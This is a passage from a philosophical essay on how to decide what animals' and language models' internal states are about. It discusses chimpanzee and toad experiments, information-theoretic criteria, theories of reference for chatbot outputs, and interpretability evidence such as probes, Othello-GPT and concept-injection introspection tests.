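Buckner also argues that chimpanzees' needs favour the view that their states are about what a rival sees, rather than about the line from its eyes to some food. The line matters to a chimpanzee only because a rival that sees the food may attack anyone who takes it. If chimpanzees had always been blind and had found food with their hands, the line would mean nothing to them. He contrasts this with the way chimpanzees choose stones for cracking nuts. They seem to take account of a stone's weight, but their states may be about how much effort it takes to lift. Effort matters to a chimpanzee in its own right, so its needs give no reason to think the states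 are about weight instead.

This argument is persuasive against the claim that the state is about lines, but it is less clear that it shows the state is about seeing. The low-ranking animal most needs to know whether the dominant will attack or take the food, and a state about the dominant's likely behaviour would meet this need just as directly as a state about what the dominant sees. On Povinelli's hypothesis, chimpanzees have states about likely behaviour.

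### Constancy across different cues

Tyler Burge's requirement of constancy, that a state stay the same while the stimulation varies, offers one possible way to decide what a state is about when the evidence doesn't settle it. Toads have some constancy. *Vision in toads* describes how they judge an object's actual size by taking account of its distance, so their response depends on more than the angle the object takes up at the eye. But size constancy doesn't help us decide whether the toad's state is about food or a small moving thing, because both have a size.

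The equivalent for seeing would be an animal that relied on many different signs that another can see, and the study of ravens is an unusually good example. When ravens that had looked through a peephole heard another raven, they guarded their hidden food more carefully if the peephole was open than if it was closed. They couldn't see the other raven's eyes or head, so a simple rule about gaze doesn't explain what they did.

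Lurz could reply that an animal might perceive all these situations as alike because each has an open line to the food. Buckner proposes an experiment that would make this harder to believe. A low-ranking chimpanzee would see the barriers from one position and the food from another, but would never see both at once or see the dominant's eyes. To choose safe food, it would have to combine the two views. But it could still be working out where the line runs, so success would show that the state can draw on scattered evidence, but not that the state is about seeing.

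### Correction after error

Buckner, developing an idea of Fred Dretske's, proposes that a state is about whatever the animal would learn to track better. This seems to offer a way to decide whether a toad's state is about food or moving strips. If the toad kept getting nothing from a cardboard strip and learned to ignore it, we might say that its state had been about food all along.

Toads stop responding to a dummy that they see repeatedly. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that this may stop them from repeatedly approaching things such as leaves in the wind. But one of the experiments makes it doubtful that the toads are correcting a mistake. Toads saw a worm-like dummy until they ignored it, and then saw a second dummy. With some pairs, the second dummy restored the toads' response when the two were shown in one order but not in the other. If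 toads learned only that one particular dummy wasn't food, a different dummy should have interested them whichever came first. Perhaps some dummies excite toads more than others, and only a more exciting one can restore their interest. Better evidence would come from a toad that snapped at a bee, got stung, and from then on avoided bees but still caught flies.

The same criterion affects how we should interpret one of Karg and colleagues' results. Their chimpanzees lost the food every time they reached under the screen, but they didn't choose the opaque box more often as the trials went on. The researchers reasonably infer from this that the chimpanzees hadn't simply learned during the test which lid brought a reward. But if a state about seeing should improve after mistakes, the lack of improvement is also evidence against such a state. This evidence is weak, because there were few trials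 and chimpanzees are slow to learn that an arbitrary colour goes with food. Buckner also allows that an animal may be unable to learn some cues.

He suggests tests that bear more directly on whether chimpanzees track sight or lines of gaze. For example, chimpanzees could compete with a blind rival, whose eyes would point at food it couldn't see. A chimpanzee that learned to ignore this rival's gaze, and then did the same with another blind rival it recognised by different signs, would be getting better at tracking sight rather than lines of gaze. A sceptic could still explain this with a rule about animals that bump into things, but would have to extend the rule each time the chimpanzee learned a new sign of blindness.

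### The strongest dependence

In *A new perspective on representational problems*, Eliasmith (2005) proposes a criterion that researchers could in principle calculate. He points out that neuroscientists usually present a known stimulus s and record the response r, which gives them p(r | s), the probability of the response given the stimulus. The animal, however, has only the response and must work out what is there, which depends on p(s | r). Calculating p(s | r) from p(r | s) with Bayes' rule also requires knowing how common each stimulus is.

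For example, suppose a frog's fibre fires for 90 per cent of passing insects and 10 per cent of drifting seeds. If an experimenter shows the frog equal numbers of each, 90 per cent of the fibre's responses will be to insects. In a pond with 20 seeds for every insect, only 0.9/(0.9 + 2), or about 31 per cent, of its responses will be to insects. An experimenter who ignored this difference would overestimate how reliably the fibre's firing indicates an insect in the pond.

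Eliasmith's hypothesis is that a neural response is about the set of causes on which it depends most strongly, taking all stimulus conditions together. One measure of this dependence is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable carries about another:

I(S; R) = Σ p(s, r) log₂ [p(s, r) / (p(s) p(r))].

Suppose a small dark thing moves near a frog in 100 out of 1,000 moments, and the frog's prey-catching state occurs in exactly those 100. The thing is an insect 90 times and a seed 10 times. In another 60 moments, an insect sits still nearby and the state doesn't occur. The state then carries about 0.47 bits of information about whether a small dark moving thing is present, but only 0.24 about whether an insect is. By Eliasmith's criterion, the state is therefore about small dark moving things, as Fodor and Neander hold, and the frog is right when it snaps at a seed.

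The criterion still allows for mistakes, because Eliasmith distinguishes what a response is about in general from what it refers to on a particular occasion. His example is H1, a blowfly neuron whose firing depends most strongly on horizontal movement. If an experimenter flashes several lights in quick succession, the neuron fires as if something were moving. Eliasmith says it then refers to the flashes, because its firing depends on them at that moment, but misrepresents them as movement.

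The same measure creates a difficulty for distal content. A signal can lose information on its way from an object to the brain, but it can't gain any. If an object affects the frog only through light at its eye, the frog's state must therefore depend on that light at least as strongly as on the object. Unless a further condition excludes the light, the state will tend to depend most strongly on the light rather than the object. The criterion also works badly for alarm states that are usually false. In the earlier example, no leopard was near in 80 per cent of the hours when a vervet's state occurred, so the state would probably depend more strongly on the sound of an alarm call than on leopards.

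Applied to apes, it would give the goggles tests very little weight. In a chimpanzee's ordinary life, a rival with an apparently clear line to some food almost always sees it, and screens that only look opaque are rare. A few dozen trials with such a screen would barely change how strongly the chimpanzee's state is associated with either seeing or lines of gaze over its lifetime. Anyone who thinks those trials are the most informative ones has to care about what the animal would do in rare situations, not only what its state has usually been associated with.

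## What the behaviour of language models shows

A large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude first learns from text that people wrote. Its developers give it part of a passage, adjust it to assign a higher probability to the text that came next, and repeat this an enormous number of times. They then train it further, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The resulting model talks about leopards, cities and dead politicians much as people do.

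This training makes it hard to infer from a language model's behaviour whether its states refer to things. A model that had learned only how people talk about leopards would still produce text that reads as if it were thinking about them. If it is equally likely to output "Leopards can climb trees" whether or not one of its states stands for leopards, that output is no evidence either way.

When ChatGPT writes "Sacramento is the capital of California", we can ask whether the word "Sacramento" refers to a city and whether a state inside ChatGPT refers to that city too. These questions are easy to confuse, but the word could refer to the city without any such state, as it does in an atlas.

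### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, explain why copied behaviour can be poor evidence. A gopher snake shakes its tail in dry brush and sounds like a rattlesnake. In a rattlesnake the sound is a good sign of venom, but gopher snakes make it because of how other animals react to the resemblance, and they have no venom. Similarly, a toy says "hello" because children will hear a greeting, not because the toy intends to greet anyone. The argument about consciousness goes as follows:

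1. If something resembles an original because of how an audience will react, the resemblance is not normally enough to show that it has what the same feature indicates in the original.
2. Many AI systems resemble people for this reason.
3. So we can't infer that these systems are conscious from features that would indicate consciousness in people.

This shows only that believing the systems are conscious requires some further argument, not that they lack consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober also apply the reasoning to knowledge, which is closer to reference. A model trained only to predict text would answer differently if people had written different things about California, even if California were the same, and its answer would not change if California had been different but the texts the same. They contrast the model with a child who repeats the word "blicket" after hearing it near a blicket.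 The child says the word because she understands that it goes with the object.

The mimicry argument partly carries over to reference, because it shows why fluent talk about Sacramento is weak evidence that a model has a state about Sacramento. But a model's dependence on text doesn't show that it has no such state. A student in Norway who has learned about California only from books would also say that Fresno is the capital if every book said so. Her belief would be false, but it would still be about California. Schwitzgebel and Pober could reply that the student has lived in a town and used a map, which connects her words with the world in ways a model's training doesn't. That may be right, but it replaces the mimicry argument with a theory of which connections reference needs.

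A mimic may also acquire a feature as a means of imitating it. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that the obvious way to keep behaving as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. This possibility matters more for reference than for consciousness, because philosophers disagree about whether any task requires consciousness, but many of them think that states that stand for things help a system respond correctly in new situations. Success on a task that no text describes is therefore better evidence of reference than a familiar remark, however fluent.

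Further training weakens the argument too, because developers can reward a model for correct answers or for achieving a goal. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept this but think models still resemble us mainly because of their early training on text.

### From answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, begin with what they think anyone can observe, which is that ChatGPT understands you when you ask for the capital of France and tells you the answer. They add the everyday principles that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, and actions come with intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. If it is, it has beliefs about Paris, and those beliefs refer to Paris. Cappelen and Dever offer this only as an argument from evidence,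 so in their view Searle's Chinese Room and Block's machine show only that the evidence could mislead us.

Cappelen and Dever defend the first step by appealing to people's skill at recognising minds. Hardly anyone thinks that a refrigerator has beliefs or that a neighbour has none, and they put our reliability at well over 99 per cent. Many people have used this skill on language models and judged that the models say and believe things. ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist, also fooled some people, but Cappelen and Dever reply that the illusion never lasted, whereas people have now had very long and varied conversations with current models.

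But people acquired this record in a world where only people could hold such conversations. A hiker who has never mistaken a stick for a rattlesnake also has an excellent record, but we can't infer from it whether he would mistake a gopher snake for one. Cappelen and Dever consider the worry that we are recognising people rather than minds, and answer that we also attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. But an author decides that the creatures in a story have minds, so readers have no chance to be wrong about them.

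The everyday connections are more persuasive. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who accepts that Claude has told him the capital of Spain but denies that it knows. They object that this denial makes Claude's success look like a fluke and gives Adam no reason to expect more correct answers. Adam does need to explain the success, and his explanation will have to mention something inside Claude that links Spain with Madrid. But this could be information about Spain and Madrid, or only about the words "Spain" and "Madrid", and we can't tell which from the correct answer.

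### Names with a history

The words in a model's answers might refer even if nothing inside the model does. On Saul Kripke's account, a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to its bearer, and people can use it without knowing anything true about the bearer. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. In one of their examples, retold in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025), Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, a result that was actually Gödel's. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, although she had never heard of him before and has no true beliefs about him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can also refer in this way, because the words it learns from are "forms with particular histories of meaningful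 use".

Steffen Koch also holds that models inherit the reference of names from the texts they are trained on. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses those texts only as data about which words follow which. On this view, ChatGPT no more takes part in a conversation among philosophers than does a person who counts how often "and" occurs in their books.

A process can pass on a word's reference without treating the word as meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example of a page that blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. They call this derivative reference, because it depends on a person's earlier use of the name.

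Models write new sentences as well as copying old ones, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how a new combination of words can mean something. They imagine a program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another name from its data. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because the program took the words from meaningful text and preserved the form of the sentence. A language model does something similar but more complicated. Whether it produces intelligible text or gibberish depends on which of the two developers train it on.

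This is a plausible account of how ChatGPT's word "Peano" could refer to Peano. But it gives us no reason to think that ChatGPT has a thought about him, since a photocopier can print a name that refers to Shakespeare without having any thought about Shakespeare.

### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for them and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from earlier texts if nobody had called him that before. In a harder version, a model would make a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which nobody could have referred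 to earlier because they didn't exist.

Perhaps some other human intention gives the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities and find a difficulty with each:

| Whose intentions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those of people who rated the model's answers | Models without this training could probably do the task well enough too |
| Those of the designers | Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and one to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred |
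| Those of the person who wrote the request | A program that generates random text could produce the same request by chance |
| Those of readers | A frog whose croak sounds like "rain" might reliably croak before rain, and listeners could learn from it, but it would not be using the English word |

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that ChatGPT's names refer because its designers intended to make a system that gives true and relevant answers, and succeeded. When a bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to a particular customer even if no employee had him in mind. A thermostat that displays "70.3 F" can state a truth because somebody designed it to display the temperature. On this account, an accidental duplicate of ChatGPT that nobody had designed or trained would state no truths.

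A defender of this view could accept the odd result about the two teams. Of two identical metal discs, one can be a coin and the other a washer because of what their makers intended. But the two models are also identical inside. If their words differ in reference only because of what the teams had in mind, then we can learn nothing about the models' inner states from what their words refer to.

Lederman and Mahowald point out that the problem disappears if GPT-4 itself intended the name to refer to Robespierre. An interpretationist can say that it did, and Smolin and Wilder's test gives some support for attributing beliefs to strong models, at least about one-off yes-or-no questions.

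Someone who rejects interpretationism can still learn something from what the model does next. Suppose a user asks where Marion Starlight was born and how she differed from Danton, and the model answers that she was born in Arras and gives Robespierre's side of their quarrel. No earlier text links the new name with Arras, so the model can't be repeating what people say about Marion Starlight and must have connected the name with what it learned from texts about Robespierre. This is good evidence that the model has a state linking the name with that information, though the state might be about the man or only about a pattern in what people have written.

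### Whether the words need intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs mean nothing, because words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning and models have no intentions of the right sort. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". In fact it is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Her listeners will think she said something true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she said something false, because what "bat" means here depends on what she had in mind. They extend this to unambiguous words, because any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something about the speaker has to connect it with one of them.

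The intentions may be implicit. Sita doesn't have to think about the conventions of English, as long as one of her concepts leads her to say the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even implicit intentions. A model first divides text into chunks based on how often letters occur together, not on what they mean. It then represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket. Its training rewards it for predicting chunks. The same type of network can also process images, brain scans or proteins, and the numbers don't indicate which kind of data they represent.

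These facts don't establish the conclusion. The shared list of numbers for "bat" is only the model's starting point. Later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, so the state that leads a model to write "bat" can differ between an answer about flying mammals and a match report. Nerve cells send similar impulses whether they carry signals from the eye or the ear, and this doesn't prevent people from thinking about what they see. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that implicit beliefs consist of inner units that correspond to things and vary systematically with them. Researchers can investigate whether a trained model has such units, but they can't rule them out from a description of how it divides up text.

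Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the comparison with a photocopier. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the training text were otherwise the same, a model trained on English* would be identical to one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to whether a text is intelligible. But a photocopier in that community would also work exactly as ours do, and its copies would mean what the English* originals meant, so the example is compatible with inherited meaning. It is a bigger problem for the view that we can find what a model's words refer to by studying the model alone, because the two models would have the same internal workings and behaviour.

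Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the outputs seem meaningful because readers give them an "ersatz meaning". If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, the reader assumes that "bats" means the animals, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant. Readers certainly do this, but they do it with human speakers too, so it doesn't show that the chatbot contributes nothing to the meaning.

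### Probes and interventions

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a language model, which they can't do with a monkey. One common tool is a probe, a small program that learns to read something off the model's activity. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain how researchers use one to look for a representation of truth:

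1. They give the model many sentences that they have labelled true or false.
2. For each sentence, they record the activity in one layer of the model as a list of numbers.
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the numbers. It never sees the sentences.
4. They test the probe on the model's activity for new sentences.

If a probe predicts the labels accurately from a model's internal activity, that activity carries information about the labels. To find out whether the model uses this information, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

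The best-known early example of both methods involves the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves, with no board or rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and a probe could read from its activity which squares held black or white discs. The researchers then altered that activity so that the probe read a different disc on a square. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, although its input had not changed. This is strong evidence that the network was using a record of the board and had not just memorised which moves tend to follow others.

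Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. If, for example, it marks the current player's discs with 1 and the opponent's with −1, a black disc gets 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, so a simple probe for "black" finds no consistent signal. Researchers who had tried only that probe might have concluded that the network had no record of the discs. Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that probes can reflect the concepts researchers bring to them.

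Othello is also an unusually easy case. The position on the board follows from the list of moves, so a network that keeps track of the moves also keeps track of the position. Facts about Sacramento do not follow in the same way from what people write about it, so a network that keeps track of the writing may not be keeping track of the city.

Probes for truth had a more difficult history. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported one in 2023 that distinguished true from false statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on sentences containing "not". Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests why. They found that models represent truth along two directions, one that works for all statements and one that reverses when the statement is negative. A simplified example, with made-up numbers, shows how this could mislead a probe:

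| Sentence | General direction | Direction that reverses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "Paris is in Spain" (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| "Paris is not in Spain" (true) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

A probe trained only on sentences like the first two may learn to classify a sentence as true whenever the sum is positive. It will then get every negative sentence wrong, while a probe that reads only the general direction will get all four right. The early failure was therefore a fault in the probe and doesn't show that the models had no general representation of truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also found that changing the activity of a large enough model could make it treat a true statement as false, or the reverse.

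Friedman and Duede point out that a probe for truth might instead detect what is reasonable or what experts widely believe, since these usually go together. Better-chosen sentences could separate some of these possibilities. But even a perfect probe for truth would show only how the model sorts whole statements. The same statements can be true under two interpretations that take "Paris" to stand for different things.

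### Cities, or what people write about them

Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks when a model's inner states are about the world rather than about text. Researchers have often found that relations among a model's states mirror relations among things. For instance, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark could read the locations of places and the dates of events from models' activity, which varied along a line with the events' dates. But texts mirror the world too, so a model might match the layout of the world's cities only because it matches patterns in what people write about them.

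Following Shea, Williams counts such a match as representation only if the relations among the states affect what the model does and the model succeeds because those relations match the ones among the cities.

Some evidence suggests that relations among a model's states affect its answers. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that when a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, it adds a list of numbers to its activity, which changes the answer it is preparing from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same list while the model was processing China, the answer moved towards "Beijing". In most of the cases they tested, adding the list made the model more likely to give the right capital.

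Success is harder to define. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard and go on writing "Warsaw". The answer "Warsaw" is still a success if the model's task is to predict what people write, but a mistake if its task is to name the capital. Like Shea, Williams looks to history to decide which task the model has. The first stage of training rewards only probable text, while later training can reward an answer because it is true. A model that has had both can therefore have the task of getting the facts right.

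Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so if they all thought that Sydney was Australia's capital, the training would favour "Sydney". This doesn't show that a model can't learn about the world from them, since pupils can learn about the world from teachers who also make mistakes. Training that checks results directly, for example by running a program the model has written, avoids the problem because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

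Even a model trained only to predict text could use a record of the world to do so. To test whether a model does this, Williams suggests an experiment like the one Shea recommends for competing correlations. People probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja, so the city most often paired with a country is not always its capital. Researchers could alter a model's states to match the real capitals more closely, then to match the common pairings instead, and see which change improved its performance more. Performance would mean correct answers for a model with the task of telling the truth, and probable answers for one trained only on text.

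Chen and colleagues have done part of this experiment. They changed models' internal states so that they fitted a city's actual coordinates less well, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. This shows that the states mattered, but the researchers didn't test whether disturbing a match with patterns in text would have had a similar effect. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

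### A planted state and the model's own report

Another experiment tests whether what a model says about itself depends on its internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded a model's activity as it processed a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. In that conversation, he told the model that he might have planted a thought and asked whether it noticed one. In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the planted state and correctly named it about 20 per cent of the time. It almost never reported one when he had planted nothing.

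In a related test, Lindsey replaced a model's previous reply with a word that didn't fit the conversation, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But it was more likely to say it had meant the word if Lindsey had planted a matching state in its earlier activity.

These results are hard to explain as just copying human talk, because the words in the conversation were the same whether or not Lindsey had planted anything. A model's report can still be good evidence of a planted state when the success rate is low. If a model reports and correctly names a planted state in 20 per cent of cases, and reports one in at most 1 per cent of cases when there is none, a correct report multiplies the odds that something was planted by at least 20.

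But the experiment doesn't show that the planted state was about bread. Lindsey labelled the state with the word he had used to produce it, and it may be about the word rather than bread. A state about the word would also make the model more likely to write "bread" in any conversation. That could explain how the model named the thought, but not why it first reported noticing one. A model can detect a change in one of its own states whether or not that state refers to anything outside the model.

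### Why researchers still need behaviour

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein think that the best way to find out whether a model has a mind is to examine its inner workings. They think our complete access to these workings makes up for having less behavioural evidence about models than about people. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have inner representations on several theories of what a representation is, but that it is less clear whether these representations guide action as beliefs do.

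Researchers who look for beliefs inside a model usually check whether a state is mostly accurate, fits with other states, occurs across many topics and guides what the model does. Friedman and Duede object that a state could meet all these conditions without being a belief, because the model might merely accept a claim. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, an engineer may believe that a bridge can hold ten tonnes but accept, for safety, that it holds only eight. If asked what the bridge can hold, she will say ten tonnes, but she won't let a nine-tonne lorry cross.

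Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that to tell them apart, researchers have to watch a model in many situations, changing its instructions, the tools it can use and what it remembers of the conversation. Training a probe on a list of true and false sentences doesn't test the model under these changes.

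The paper compares this with research on weakly electric fish. Biologists had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They realised only when they watched the fish hunt that prey produce much narrower signals. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

This is a convincing case against using probes alone, but researchers can also run a probe while they vary the situation. The argument matters less for reference than for belief, because the engineer's state is about the bridge whether she believes or only accepts that it holds eight tonnes. Similarly, a model that only accepted that Canberra is Australia's capital could still have a state about Canberra.

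Varied behaviour could also help with reference by putting a model in situations where human text is little use. Suppose a model controls the heating in a new building that nobody has written about. It may have learned from text that draughts can distort sensor readings, but not that the third-floor sensor is in a draught. If it discovers this from the readings, corrects for the draught, and stops correcting when someone moves the sensor, patterns in what people have written can't explain its success. The model must be keeping track of something about the building, or at least about the readings from its sensors. Researchers could then look for the state that seems to stand for the sensor, alter that state, and see whether the model overheats the third floor.
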